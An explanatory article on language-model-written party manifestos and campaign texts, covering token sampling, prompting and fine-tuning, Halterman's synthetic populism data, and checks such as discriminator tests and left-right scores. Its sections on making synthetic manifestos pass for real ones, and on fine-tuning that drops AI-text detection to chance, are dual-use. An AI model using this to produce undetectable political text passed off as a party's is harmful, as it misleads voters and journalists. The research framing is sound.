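# Political manifestos and campaign texts written by language models, across languages and countries

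## What is a party manifesto, and how does a language model write one?

A party manifesto, also called a programme or platform in some countries, is a document that sets out a political party's positions and promises before an election. Parties usually spend months writing one. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce something that looks like a manifesto in minutes, along with accompanying speeches and campaign messages. It can do this in dozens of languages. Researchers call such output synthetic text.

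Political scientists were early to use model-written political text as research material. Halterman (2023), in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, had a model write populist manifesto statements in 22 languages for 27 European countries, to train software that detects populism. Populist statements are, roughly, those that set ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Candidates, legislators and covert propagandists have since used model-written text for their own purposes.

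### What a manifesto is for

Courts do not generally enforce manifestos, so the pressure on a party to follow its manifesto is political. Braun and Carteny (2026), in *Party manifestos and political representation*, describe a manifesto as a way to inform voters of what the party intends and to constrain the people they elect, who have a published line to keep to. Lehmann (2025), in *Party manifestos*, adds functions that have little to do with voters: rival parties learn where the party stands, members of parliament use the manifesto as a guideline, and writing it helps the party hold together and think about itself. Harmel, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifestos and the "two faces" of parties*, point out that the party therefore uses the same text to project an image to voters and an identity to its own members.

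*Manifesto Functions*, by Eder, Jenny and Müller, lists three uses of a manifesto in a campaign: candidates can look up the party's valid positions, the party can keep its campaign consistent, and campaigners have something to hand out. A candidate asked about fishing quotas at a public meeting, for example, can check the manifesto instead of inventing an answer. After the election, each party uses its own manifesto as a starting point in coalition talks. Lehmann credits manifestos with a huge impact on those talks and on what governing parties then do.

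According to Braun and Carteny, a small group of specialists usually drafts the manifesto, and a party congress regularly discusses and approves it. Practice varies, and in Austria one coordinator or a small task force gathers text from ministries, members of parliament and friendly interest groups, circulates drafts for comment, and usually takes the result to the party executive instead of a congress. Much of the work is therefore getting people to agree. A language model can shorten the drafting, but the final text still gets its authority from the people who approved it.

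A manifesto sets out the whole party's positions on nearly every policy area, and some run to more than 150 pages. Other campaign texts are narrower. A speech is for one speaker and one occasion. A leaflet lists two or three promises for one district, and a social media post often has room for only one promise.

### Who reads it

Few members of the public read political manifestos. Whitestone Insight (2024), a British polling company, surveyed 2,000 UK adults in mid-June 2024, three weeks before a general election, and found that only 11% had ever read one (14% of men, 9% of women). The share who read one in any given campaign must be smaller still.

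Voters may still learn the contents second-hand. Lehmann reports that the media convey them well. *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) partly supports this. It compared the positions parties take in manifestos with those in media coverage across several regions of Europe, and found strong agreement except on democracy and corruption. But the two sources differed a good deal in how much space they gave each issue, especially for niche parties and for less prominent issues outside economics. Someone who relies on the news might have a fair idea of where a small party stands on immigration, for example, but a much poorer idea of how much of its manifesto covers the issue.

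There is also some evidence that manifestos themselves do not change how the public perceives parties. *Do Voters Respond to Party Manifestos or to a Wider Information Environment?* (Adams, Ezrow and Somer-Topcu, 2014) found that citizens did not change their perception of a party's position on European integration in response to its manifesto. Their perceptions did track those of political experts, who have much more to go on than one document. The study covers only this issue, which may not be the one voters follow most closely.

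The regular readers of a manifesto are journalists, rival parties, the party's own candidates and officials, interest groups and academics. Most people who read a synthetic manifesto would therefore know the party well and notice anything out of character. Synthetic leaflets and posts would mostly reach people without that knowledge.

### The Manifesto Project

Academics have collected and analysed manifestos since 1979 through the Manifesto Project, based at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and the University of Göttingen. The project covers over 1,000 parties in more than 50 countries, from 1945 onwards (Lehmann, Franzmann and colleagues, 2024, *Manifesto Project Dataset*). The labelled text amounts to 5,000 manifestos and over three million sentences, according to Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language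 Understanding*. Labelling it took hundreds of trained people, and the project and a similar one on policy agendas together took decades of work and millions of dollars.

The people who label manifestos are called coders. A coder first splits the manifesto into quasi-sentences, each of which is a sentence, or part of one, that makes a single statement. The coder then gives each quasi-sentence one policy category. Cova (2023), in *Back to the Basics*, counts 56 categories in seven domains, from external relations to social groups.

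The invented sentence "We will lower rents and increase aid to our former colonies" makes two promises, so it becomes two quasi-sentences. The promise of aid belongs in category 101, "Foreign Special Relationships: Positive". The Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025) reserves this category for favourable mentions of countries with which the manifesto's country has a special tie. For Britain that means former colonies, for Sweden the rest of Scandinavia, and for Germany East Germany, which shows how old the scheme is. A hostile mention of the same countries would go into category 102. The promise on rents is harder to place because it could count as economic policy or as welfare, and the coder has to choose.

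Cova notes that the coding rules don't depend on language, but a coder has to know Polish to see where one Polish statement ends and the next begins. The project hires native speakers for this reason. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) describes how the project prepares them with a reliability test for training and a handbook on selecting documents, finding the units and applying the categories.

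Anyone generating political text can use the archive's thousands of real manifestos to show a model a party's style, and its labels to evaluate the result, for instance with a left-right score that sets right-wing statements against left-wing ones. But Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, observe that nearly all manifestos are coded only once, by a single coder. Benoit and colleagues add that coding is too expensive to repeat, so nobody knows how closely a second round would match the first. When a synthetic manifesto's labels differ from those in the archive, part of the difference may therefore come from the coder. Political scientists still rely on the data, and by April 2025 the project listed 785 peer-reviewed publications by outside researchers.

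### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Halterman gives the example of "the capital of Germany is", after which "Berlin" should get the highest probability. The probability of a whole text W, made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, is the product of all these steps:

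p(W) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | wₙ₋₁, …, w₁) = ∏ p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁, …, w₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns 0.20 to "We" as the opening of a text, 0.50 to "will" after "We", 0.02 to "lower" after "We will", 0.15 to "rents" after "We will lower", and 0.20 to a full stop after "We will lower rents". The sentence "We will lower rents." then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.02 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.00006, or six in 100,000. Any particular sentence is improbable because so many others are possible, so a low probability doesn't mean the sentence is bad.

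The program computes the probabilities for the next token, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. Many current chatbots generate notes or a rough draft before the answer, using the same process.

The probabilities come from training. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program goes through an enormous collection of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Halterman contrasts this with a Markov chain, a much older technique that counts how often each word followed the previous few words in its source texts. A Markov chain can continue "We will lower" only with words that followed that phrase in those texts. A language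 model uses far more of the preceding text and can give sensible probabilities to combinations that never occurred in training.

### Three ways to steer the text

Given this formula, the model's output can be changed through the parameters, the earlier tokens, or the way the next token is drawn. Suppose someone wants a manifesto for an invented tenants' party, and only four words can follow "We will lower". The numbers below are also invented, except for the two temperature columns, which are calculated from the first column.

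| Next token | No steering | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| prices | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| rents | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| tariffs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a chosen set of texts, here the past manifestos of tenants' parties. "Rents" then becomes the most likely continuation even when the instructions don't mention housing. Halterman, who calls this "adaptation", recommends it when the desired text is very different from the model's training data. It also gives the user real texts to compare with the result. Fine-tuning requires such a set of texts, some programming and computing power, and either access to the parameters or a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. Benoit and colleagues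 point to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as the ones that researchers can adapt directly.

Prompting changes the earlier tokens and leaves the parameters unchanged. The user can write the beginning of a document, such as the heading "Tenants' Party: our plan for housing", and let the model continue it. Newer models also accept a description of the desired text. Halterman's example is a request for a press release in the style of a Republican member of the House of Representatives. With either method, "We will lower" can now follow words about tenants, which changes the probabilities of the next token. Prompts are easy to revise, and researchers can publish them so that others can judge, for example, whether a prompt's definition of populism is fair.

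Halterman worries that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the output. Benoit and colleagues later had models score party positions using nine wordings of the prompts, and found that small changes made no important difference. But their task was narrower, since a number on a seven-point scale can vary much less than ten pages on housing.

Sampling settings affect only the draw. The simplest rule, greedy sampling, always takes the likeliest token, so the sentence would always promise lower taxes. Temperature, written T, allows for more variety. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

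new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, the most likely word becomes even more likely, and the text becomes plainer and more repetitive. At T = 2, the probabilities are more even, and even "tariffs" has a 12% chance. Two other common settings remove the least likely words. "Top K" keeps a fixed number of words, so K = 2 leaves only "taxes" and "prices". "Top P" keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, so P = 0.9 keeps "rents" but removes "tariffs". Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same text every time. Benoit and colleagues found that some of their models still gave slightly different outputs from run to run.

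Temperature never changes the order of the candidates. In the table, "taxes" stays ahead of "rents" at both temperatures. Sampling settings can make a text livelier or duller, but getting a general-purpose model to write like a tenants' party requires prompting or fine-tuning, and people often combine these methods.

### From an English prompt to a Polish or Greek sentence

Nothing in this procedure is specific to English. Large models are trained on text in many languages, and a single set of parameters has to predict all of it. Some of that text, such as translated books and official documents, appears in several languages. The model predicts both languages better if it treats the English "rents" and the Polish "czynsze" similarly, so training tends to give such words similar internal representations. What the model learns about housing policy from English text then carries over, at least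 in part, to Polish.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "Write in Polish", is part of the earlier text from which the model predicts the next token, and it makes Polish tokens far more probable than English ones. The first Polish words then make more Polish likely. The model doesn't have to write an English sentence first and translate it word by word. The Polish for "We will lower rents" is "Obniżymy czynsze", which has two words instead of four because the verb form already contains "we" and "will".

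In Greek the sentence is "Θα μειώσουμε τα ενοίκια", and the model chooses the promise one token earlier than in English. Greek puts an article before the noun, and the article has to match the noun's gender, so it is "τους" for taxes, "τις" for prices and "τα" for rents. Once the model has sampled "τα", it is very unlikely to promise lower taxes or prices.

Benoit and colleagues tested how well language models interpret manifestos in different languages. They gave 235 manifestos in 21 languages to three commercial models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), asked for short English summaries of what each manifesto said on six issues, and had the models score the summaries. The average scores correlated highly with the ratings of country specialists. Translating the manifestos into English first tended to weaken this agreement. The study only tested writing in English,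 so a model that can summarise a Greek manifesto in English might still be unable to write a convincing one in Greek.

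## How were manifesto statements generated in 22 languages, and did they match real ones?

Halterman wanted to build a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to find populist sentences in European manifestos. A classifier normally learns from examples that people have labelled, but nobody had published a labelled set of populist manifesto sentences. Making one is slow because these sentences are rare. If one sentence in 200 is populist, coders have to read about 20,000 to find 100 examples, and these coders would have needed to know 22 languages between them.

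His solution was to have a language model write the examples. The labels came from the prompts, so if he asked for populist statements, everything the model wrote was labelled populist and nobody had to read it first. He released the experiment as a preprint in February 2023 and published a revised version, with some different tests, in the journal *Political Analysis* in January 2025.

### What counts as populism

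The definition comes from the political scientist Cas Mudde, who in 2004 described populism as an ideology in which society is split into two uniform and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and politics should express the people's general will. Political scientists call this ideology "thin" because it has no policy programme. A left-wing party can combine it with higher taxes on banks, and a right-wing party with lower immigration. The invented promise "We will halve immigration" is therefore not populist, and ordinary criticism of the government isn't either. The invented sentence "The elites opened our borders behind the people's back" is populist.

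*Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now accept the contrast between people and elite as a defining feature of populism, but measure it in very different ways. Some count words from a list, which requires a new list for each language and misses much of the context. Others ask experts on each country to rate its parties, but experts tend to compare a party with its domestic rivals and often have strong prior views about who is populist. Coders can also label single sentences, or use holistic grading, which means reading a whole speech and giving it one grade from 0 to 2.

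Jung and colleagues favour holistic grading because a speaker can spread a populist argument over many sentences. An invented example is "They closed our hospital. They sold our railway. Nobody asked us." No single sentence sets a pure people against a corrupt elite, but together the three come close. A sentence classifier would probably miss this, but it has the advantage of showing how much of a long document is populist, and where.

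### An earlier shortcut and what went wrong

An earlier method, by Di Cocco and Monechi, also avoided labelling sentences by hand. They started from the PopuList, an expert-made list of populist and radical parties in Europe. They labelled every sentence in a listed populist party's manifesto "populist" and every other sentence "not populist", then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. In 2022 they published a corrigendum and addendum to their original article because some of their data had the wrong labels.

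Halterman cites Michael Jankowski and Robert Huber's criticism of this method. Most of what a populist party writes is not populist, so a pledge to repair roads gets wrongly labeled populist. The classifier can also use anything that distinguishes the parties, including their names. In Germany, the two most informative words came from the names of the two listed parties, the Left and the AfD, and the classifier marked every sentence containing "AfD" as populist. In Spain, four of the top five words were Catalan, because the only Catalan manifestos in the data came from a party on the list.

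In the Austrian data, manifestos of the two big mainstream parties were mislabelled as the populist Freedom Party's, yet the Freedom Party still came out as strongly populist. The critics then shuffled the labels at random, 500 times for each country. Parties with a populist label still got high scores, and the scores still correlated with a separate expert survey, at 0.69 on average. So the original method's good agreement with experts was no evidence that it had detected populism.

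### The prompts

Halterman needed individually labeled sentences without party names, which the classifier could have learned to rely on. He wrote two prompts for populist sentences, both in English, with blanks for a country and a language. The first restates Mudde's definition of populism in everyday words and asks for 10 statements that a populist party in that country might make. The second describes a party that wants to take power back for ordinary people and asks for 12 statements in the style of a manifesto. In the second prompt, the elite includes unelected bureaucrats and big business as well as politicians, because measures of populism sometimes overlook elites outside politics.

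One statement generated for Ireland begins [SYNTH] "We believe that the people of Ireland are sovereign" and goes on to say that the government should be accountable to them. Plenty of mainstream parties could endorse that statement, which doesn't mention a corrupt elite. But the experiment relies on the assumption that every answer to a populist prompt is populist.

The model was GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to the preprint, but GPT-3.5-turbo according to the published article. Halterman collected 5,357 populist sentences by going through the countries and languages and varying the sampling settings.

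The classifier also needed examples of ordinary manifesto language. The prompts for these used the Manifesto Project's descriptions of its ten most common policy categories, such as welfare state expansion and economic orthodoxy. Because measures of populism often also capture simple opposition to whoever is in power, he added about ten prompts of his own. Several were for parties with a grievance, such as one that criticises its rival's foreign policy, one that complains about unemployment, and one that attacks populism as a threat to the country. Together these prompts produced 36,509 non-populist sentences.

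One of the ten policy categories was political corruption, so the training data labelled many complaints about corrupt politicians as "not populist". That should help the classifier separate populism from ordinary anger about corruption, but some of those sentences probably did set the people against the elite, and so trained it to classify populist statements as not populist.

Halterman trained the classifier using a small multilingual model that converts each sentence into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings, whatever their language. Training moved the embeddings of sentences with the same label closer together and those with different labels farther apart. The classifier gives any sentence a populism score between 0 and 1.

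### Tests on synthetic sentences and on policy categories

On synthetic sentences held back from training, the classifier gave the right label 93% of the time, an accuracy of 0.93. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the sentences were not populist:

36,509 / (36,509 + 5,357) = 0.87

A program that always answered "not populist" would have an accuracy of about 0.87 if the test set had the same balance as the whole collection.

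The macro F1 score, which was 0.85, is harder to inflate in this way. It starts from two numbers for each category. Precision is the share of sentences placed in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of sentences belonging there that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two categories. The program that labels every sentence "not populist" scores 0.93 on non-populist sentences and 0 on populist ones, so its macro F1 is about 0.47. The classifier had clearly learned to tell apart the output of the two kinds of prompt. But the same model had written all the sentences, and real parties might express populism differently.

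Halterman added a test to the published article on ten policy categories, for which the Manifesto Project has plenty of real labels. For each category, he trained one classifier on synthetic sentences and another on the same number of real ones, then tested both on real manifesto text. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Policy category | Trained on synthetic sentences | Trained on real sentences |
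|---|---|---|
| Culture | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Agriculture and farmers | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Freedom and human rights | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Welfare state expansion | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Political corruption | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Economic orthodoxy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Market regulation | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Incentives for business | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Sustainability | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Underprivileged minority groups | 0.44 | 0.67 |

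Real sentences did better than synthetic ones in every category, with an average of 0.67 against 0.58. He concludes that the synthetic sentences worked almost as well, which is fair for culture and farming, but the gap is widest for minority groups. Either the model's sentences about minorities differ from what parties actually write, or they differ from what coders put in that category.

### Tests on real populism

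The published article also reports a test on hand-labelled English sentences. Halterman took the 100 sentences with the highest populism scores, the 100 with the lowest and 250 from in between. After he removed section titles and fragments, 409 remained, of which 71 were labelled populist. The classifier found about 39 of the 71 (a recall of 0.55) and wrongly flagged about 20 others (a precision of 0.66).

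The model's accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for always answering "not populist", and its macro F1 was 0.76. These figures don't apply directly to a whole manifesto, because the sample deliberately contains far more extreme scores than ordinary manifesto text. The model still missed almost half of the populist sentences, which is a serious weakness because English is probably its best language.

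The preprint had a different test, not included in the published article, that covered whole parties in many countries. Halterman averaged the scores of all the sentences in each manifesto and compared the result with the party's rating in the PopuList. Populist parties had higher averages, and the link was statistically significant (at the 0.0001 level) but weak. The AUC was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen populist party has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen non-populist one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

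Some individual sentences look much better. The three highest-scoring sentences from the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a populist party, were "Politics is corrupted by self-interest and big business", one attacking professional politicians who want to run people's lives, and "An unaccountable elite revels in mutual back-scratching and cronyism". All three fit Mudde's definition. But the first is very close to the wording of the second prompt, which describes self-interested elites and big business corrupting politics and also mentions cronyism. These examples therefore show that the classifier can find populism when it is worded like the prompt, but they are weaker evidence that it recognises other kinds.

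The preprint lists ten manifestos by populist parties in which no sentence scored above 0.5. Four are Italian: those of the People of Freedom and the Northern League in 2013, and of Go Italy and Brothers of Italy in 2018. The others come from Greece, Germany, Latvia, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. The ten manifestos' average scores range from 0.05 to 0.10. A stray "3." in a UKIP manifesto scored 0.09, higher than the average for nine of the ten.

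### Caricatures or sober manifestos?

Halterman thinks the classifier is mostly right about these ten, and that some populist parties write sober manifestos. He picked one of the ten at random, the Northern League's 2013 manifesto, and read it in full. The most populist lines he could find included a promise to halve the salaries of members of parliament, an end to public funding for parties and the slogan "More Europe of Peoples, less Euro-bureaucracy". He judged that none was both openly hostile to elites and on the side of ordinary people. A more generous reader might count the slogan as populist, but the document as a whole doesn't seem strongly so.

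A populist party has good reasons to limit the populist language in its manifesto. Most of the readers are insiders, and a party that hopes to join a coalition may not want to insult its future partners in writing. Halterman cites research suggesting that parties use more populist language when they are in opposition or expect to do badly. Rooduijn and Pauwels, who had earlier coded European manifestos by hand, found that even in the most populist one only about 15% of the content was populist. Researchers can also look for populism in other texts. In *Measuring and Understanding Parties' Anti-elite Strategies*, Licht, Abou-Chadi and colleagues used parties' Twitter posts from 20 countries to measure their attacks on elites.

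The less flattering explanation is that the model wrote textbook populism and the classifier learned to recognise only that. The low recall in English and the resemblance between the top UKIP sentence and the prompt both support this. Style may also matter. The Northern League's lines are short and often lack a verb, whereas the model's published examples are complete sentences beginning with "We". A classifier trained on sentences like these could miss populism in the League's lines.

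Language is another possible explanation, since none of the ten manifestos comes from an English-speaking country. Halterman points out that the training sentences covered all 22 languages, so none was new to the classifier. But he had no labelled populist sentences in languages other than English to test it on, and left that for future work. Nobody knows whether the synthetic Latvian sentences, for example, resembled what a Latvian populist would write. Halterman did test how easily a program can tell real from synthetic text, but he used tweets about the war in Ukraine, so the results don't show how realistic the manifesto sentences were.

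Both explanations are probably partly right. A classifier that misses almost half of the populist sentences in its own hand-labelled test must be underestimating some parties. But even a perfect classifier can't find populism that a party left out of its manifesto, and the PopuList rates parties, not documents. The hand reading supports a low score for one manifesto out of ten, and the person who did it had also designed the prompts. Native speakers could settle much of this by labelling the other nine without knowing the classifier's scores.

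### Why not let the model label the real sentences?

Halterman justifies the synthetic text partly on cost. He raises the objection that a model able to write populist sentences can presumably also recognise them, which would make the synthetic text unnecessary. But the Manifesto Project had about 1.1 million sentences, and labelling them all with prompts of around 1,000 tokens each, at $0.005 per 1,000 tokens, would have cost $5,500. Generating the training sentences cost about $2, and the small classifier could then label everything on his own computer.

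His other reasons are that companies change or withdraw their models, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the labelling, and that it is hard to tell why a large model chose a particular label. With synthetic text, a researcher can publish the training sentences and the classifier for anyone to inspect.

The cost argument no longer holds. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, rate 18,263 sentences from British manifestos on economic and social policy. At OpenAI's lower price for jobs that can wait up to a day, 1,000 ratings cost about $0.009, so 1.1 million would cost around $10. The same number would cost about $20 for the most expensive of their seven tasks, which didn't involve manifestos. The manifesto ratings also agreed closely with those of experts, though left and right are easier to define than populism.

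Repeating work done with commercial models is still a problem. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent GPT-6 Luna the same request twice, it gave the same answer 95% to 97% of the time. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that came close to Luna on the manifestos. Researchers can keep a copy of such a model and run it themselves, so nobody can withdraw it.

The best evidence on populism comes from speeches. Jung and colleagues gave ten models the same training as human holistic graders, including ten sample speeches with scores from 0.0 (Tony Blair) to 2.0 (Evo Morales), and asked them to grade 12 speeches from Britain, Turkey and Montenegro. The best models were off by an average of about 0.15 points or less on the two-point scale. But nearly all the British and Montenegrin speeches had scores close to zero, so the Turkish ones were the main test. The models also had to explain each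 grade, which researchers can check, although a model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it arrived at the number.

Someone starting this project today would probably label the real sentences directly with an open-weight model. Synthetic examples are still useful when researchers want a small, fast classifier whose training data they can publish, or when a category has too few real examples to learn from.

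### Rules for marking synthetic text

A file of more than 40,000 invented party statements could cause trouble if someone mistook them for real ones. Halterman therefore proposes that researchers attach a disclaimer directly to synthetic text whenever they save it. His template warns readers not to trust the content and states why it was generated, with the name and email address of the person who generated it. He says researchers should remove the disclaimer only temporarily, as the last step before training a classifier.

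People who label synthetic text should know that it is synthetic and probably contains factual errors, and the labelling software should display the same warning. Publications should clearly mark every example, for instance with [SYNTH], and explain how the researchers used the text and what biases it may have. Researchers should also check that a classifier trained on the text doesn't rely on stereotypes about social groups.

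The strictest rule is that researchers can use synthetic manifestos to teach a program to recognise populist language, but not to draw conclusions about what parties or voters believe. In the published version, Halterman tells researchers to discard the synthetic text after training and analyse only real text. But he also recommends publishing the training sentences so that others can reproduce the work, so in practice the text stays in circulation and every copy needs to carry the disclaimer.

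## How can a generated manifesto be checked against real ones?

Halterman needed sentences to train a classifier, so he could judge them partly by how well the classifier worked. Anyone who wants a synthetic manifesto to pass for a real party's has to compare it with real manifestos directly. A program can try to tell the synthetic texts from the real ones, and researchers can compare the texts' left-right positions and how much space they give each issue. People who know the party can also judge passages without being told which are real. Each check measures something different, and a poor imitation can pass any one of them.

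### The discriminator test

In a discriminator test, a researcher trains a classifier to tell real texts from synthetic ones, then tests it on texts it hasn't seen. The worse it does, the more alike the two kinds are. Halterman used the test to choose sampling settings for generating tweets about the war in Ukraine. He fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on about 20,000 tweets from four accounts that reported on the fighting.

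He tried 56 combinations of settings: seven temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8, four values of top P from 0.8 to 0.99, and either one or three passes through the tweets during fine-tuning. For each combination, he generated 1,000 synthetic tweets and drew 1,000 real ones. He trained a classifier on 75% of these tweets and tested it on the other 500. He did this 10 times per combination, with different real tweets and a different split each time, and averaged the accuracy.

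The classifier's accuracy at telling synthetic tweets from real ones ranged from 0.98 for the worst settings to 0.64 for the best. Half of the 500 tweets were real, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. Even the best synthetic tweets therefore differed from real ones in ways that a fairly simple program could learn.

The test picked out more useful text. When Halterman trained another program to find the names of weapons in tweets, 200 real tweets were about as useful as 300 synthetic ones generated with the best settings, or 500 generated with settings he hadn't tuned.

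But the test doesn't check facts. One of the first ten tweets he generated with the best settings calls a ship [SYNTH] "the USS Abraham Lincoln (DDG 71)". The Abraham Lincoln is an aircraft carrier, and DDG 71 is the number of a destroyer, the USS Ross. A synthetic manifesto could credit a law to the wrong government and still pass. A model that copied real manifestos could also pass, because a classifier can't tell a text from its duplicate.

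A low accuracy also applies only to the classifier that produced it, and a stronger one might find differences that Halterman's missed. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used the same design for social media replies, with a classifier based on BERT, a small language model. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested a single clue, how high the words of a social media text rank among a language model's predictions. For text by GPT-4o, this clue had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.92, depending on which model made the predictions. After fine-tuning, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, about chance, but a classifier trained on examples could still use other clues. Real and generated parliamentary texts seem easier to tell apart. The classifiers in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) labelled 95% of British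 and 97% of Swedish paragraphs correctly.

A classifier can also tell real manifestos from synthetic ones by trivial features, such as page numbers, headings and candidates' names, if the synthetic text lacks them. Researchers therefore have to clean both texts in the same way first. Halterman didn't report a discriminator test for his synthetic manifesto sentences, although the Manifesto Project's archive could have supplied real ones for comparison.

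### The left-right score

The Manifesto Project's left-right score, which political scientists also call RILE, is the percentage of right-wing statements minus the percentage of left-wing ones:

score = 100 × (R − L) / N

R is the number of quasi-sentences in right-wing categories, L is the number in left-wing ones, and N is the total. The score can range from −100 to +100. *Multilingual estimation of political-party positioning* (Nikolaev, Ceron and Padó, 2023) lists the categories on each side. The right-wing ones include law and order, free enterprise and support for the military, and the left-wing ones include welfare expansion, nationalisation and support for labour groups. Environmental protection is on neither list, so quasi-sentences about a green party's main subject count only towards N.

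Suppose a manifesto has 400 quasi-sentences, of which 90 are right-wing and 130 left-wing. Its score is 100 × (90 − 130) / 400 = −10, slightly left of centre. Both of these invented manifestos fit that description:

| Category | Counts as | Manifesto A | Manifesto B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare state expansion | left | 90 | 20 |
| Education expansion | left | 40 | 10 |
| Nationalisation | left | 0 | 60 |
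| Support for labour groups | left | 0 | 40 |
| Law and order | right | 60 | 10 |
| Free enterprise | right | 30 | 0 |
| Support for the military | right | 0 | 50 |
| Traditional morality | right | 0 | 30 |
| Environmental protection | neither | 120 | 20 |
| Agriculture and farmers | neither | 60 | 160 |

Very different manifestos can get the same left-right score. Manifesto A promises better schools and pensions, cleaner rivers and more police, while Manifesto B promises to help farmers, nationalise industries and enlarge the army. Both score −10, as would a manifesto with 40 left-wing statements and 360 that count as neither left nor right. The score also ignores how strong a promise is, since raising pensions by 1% and doubling them each count as one statement in favour of welfare.

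A manifesto's score can be nearly right even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. Nikolaev and colleagues trained a model on labelled manifestos from before 2019 and tested it on later ones. It labelled only 54% of the statements correctly, yet the scores calculated from its labels put the manifestos in almost the same order as the scores from human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be the same order). When they tested a similar model on countries missing from its training data, it labelled 46% of statements correctly and the correlation fell to 0.73. Mistakes in one direction largely cancel those in the other, so a matching score is weak evidence that the individual statements match.

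### Asking and averaging

Researchers can also ask a model directly for a manifesto's position. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2024) gave models one sentence at a time and asked where it stood on a scale. In the prompt for tweets, 0 means extremely left, 100 means extremely right, and the model answers "NA" if the text isn't political. A manifesto's position is the average of the numerical answers. If four sentences get 20, 30, 70 and NA, the average is (20 + 30 + 70) / 3 = 40.

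This method can pick up how strongly a party argues its case, which a count of categories misses. Benoit and colleagues compare a passage from Marx's *Das Kapital*, which likens capital to a vampire, with a British Liberal Democrat promise to set up an independent review of the living wage. Both passages favour workers, but a model can place Marx much further to the left.

Le Mens and Gallego tested the method on 18 British manifestos, those of the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats at six elections from 1987 to 2010. Political scientists had already rated them sentence by sentence. Le Mens and Gallego also tested the method on 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies, given in 10 languages, which crowd workers had rated in translation. In 2026 Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated both tests with newer models. The table shows how closely each model's positions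 correlated with the human ratings.

| Texts rated | GPT-4o (original study) | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, economic policy | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Manifestos, social policy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Speeches on coal subsidies | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The newer models had little room to improve. The results are impressive, but the manifestos come from three well-known parties in one country, and most synthetic manifestos will be harder to place.

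In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) tried the method on 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. Three models rated every sentence on environmental protection and climate change. For 25 of the parties, they could compare the averages with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which country specialists place parties on policy scales. The two rankings of the parties agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the environment and 0.86 for climate. But the models placed the parties about 0.7 to 0.8 points greener than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 5.

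Corti and Siraj think this is mainly because parties promise more in manifestos than experts expect them to do. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because the models differed in how green they rated the same sentences. They also classed different sentences as relevant, with GPT-4o including about 4%, Claude 23% and Gemini 25%. An average of only the relevant sentences can therefore depend on very few sentences.

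Benoit and colleagues found a similar gap on decentralisation. Experts place parties all along the scale from central to local power, but nearly all the manifestos favour some decentralisation. If a generated manifesto for a party that experts consider centralist argued for taking powers away from the regions, it would match the party's reputation but be unlike most real manifestos. It is better to compare a generated manifesto with the party's real ones, scored by the same model, than with an expert's rating of the party.

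Averages also hide contradictions. A manifesto in which half the sentences score 10 and half score 90 has the same average as one in which every sentence scores 50. Comparing the spread of the sentence scores would show the difference, and the model has already produced those scores.

### How much space each issue gets

A content check compares the share of each policy category in the two texts. One simple measure of the difference is

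D = ½ × Σₖ |sₖ − rₖ|

where sₖ is the share of category k in the synthetic manifesto and rₖ its share in the real one. D is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the texts have no category in common. For manifestos A and B above, D is 0.70. In other words, 280 of A's 400 statements would have to move to another category to match B, even though the left-right scores are identical.

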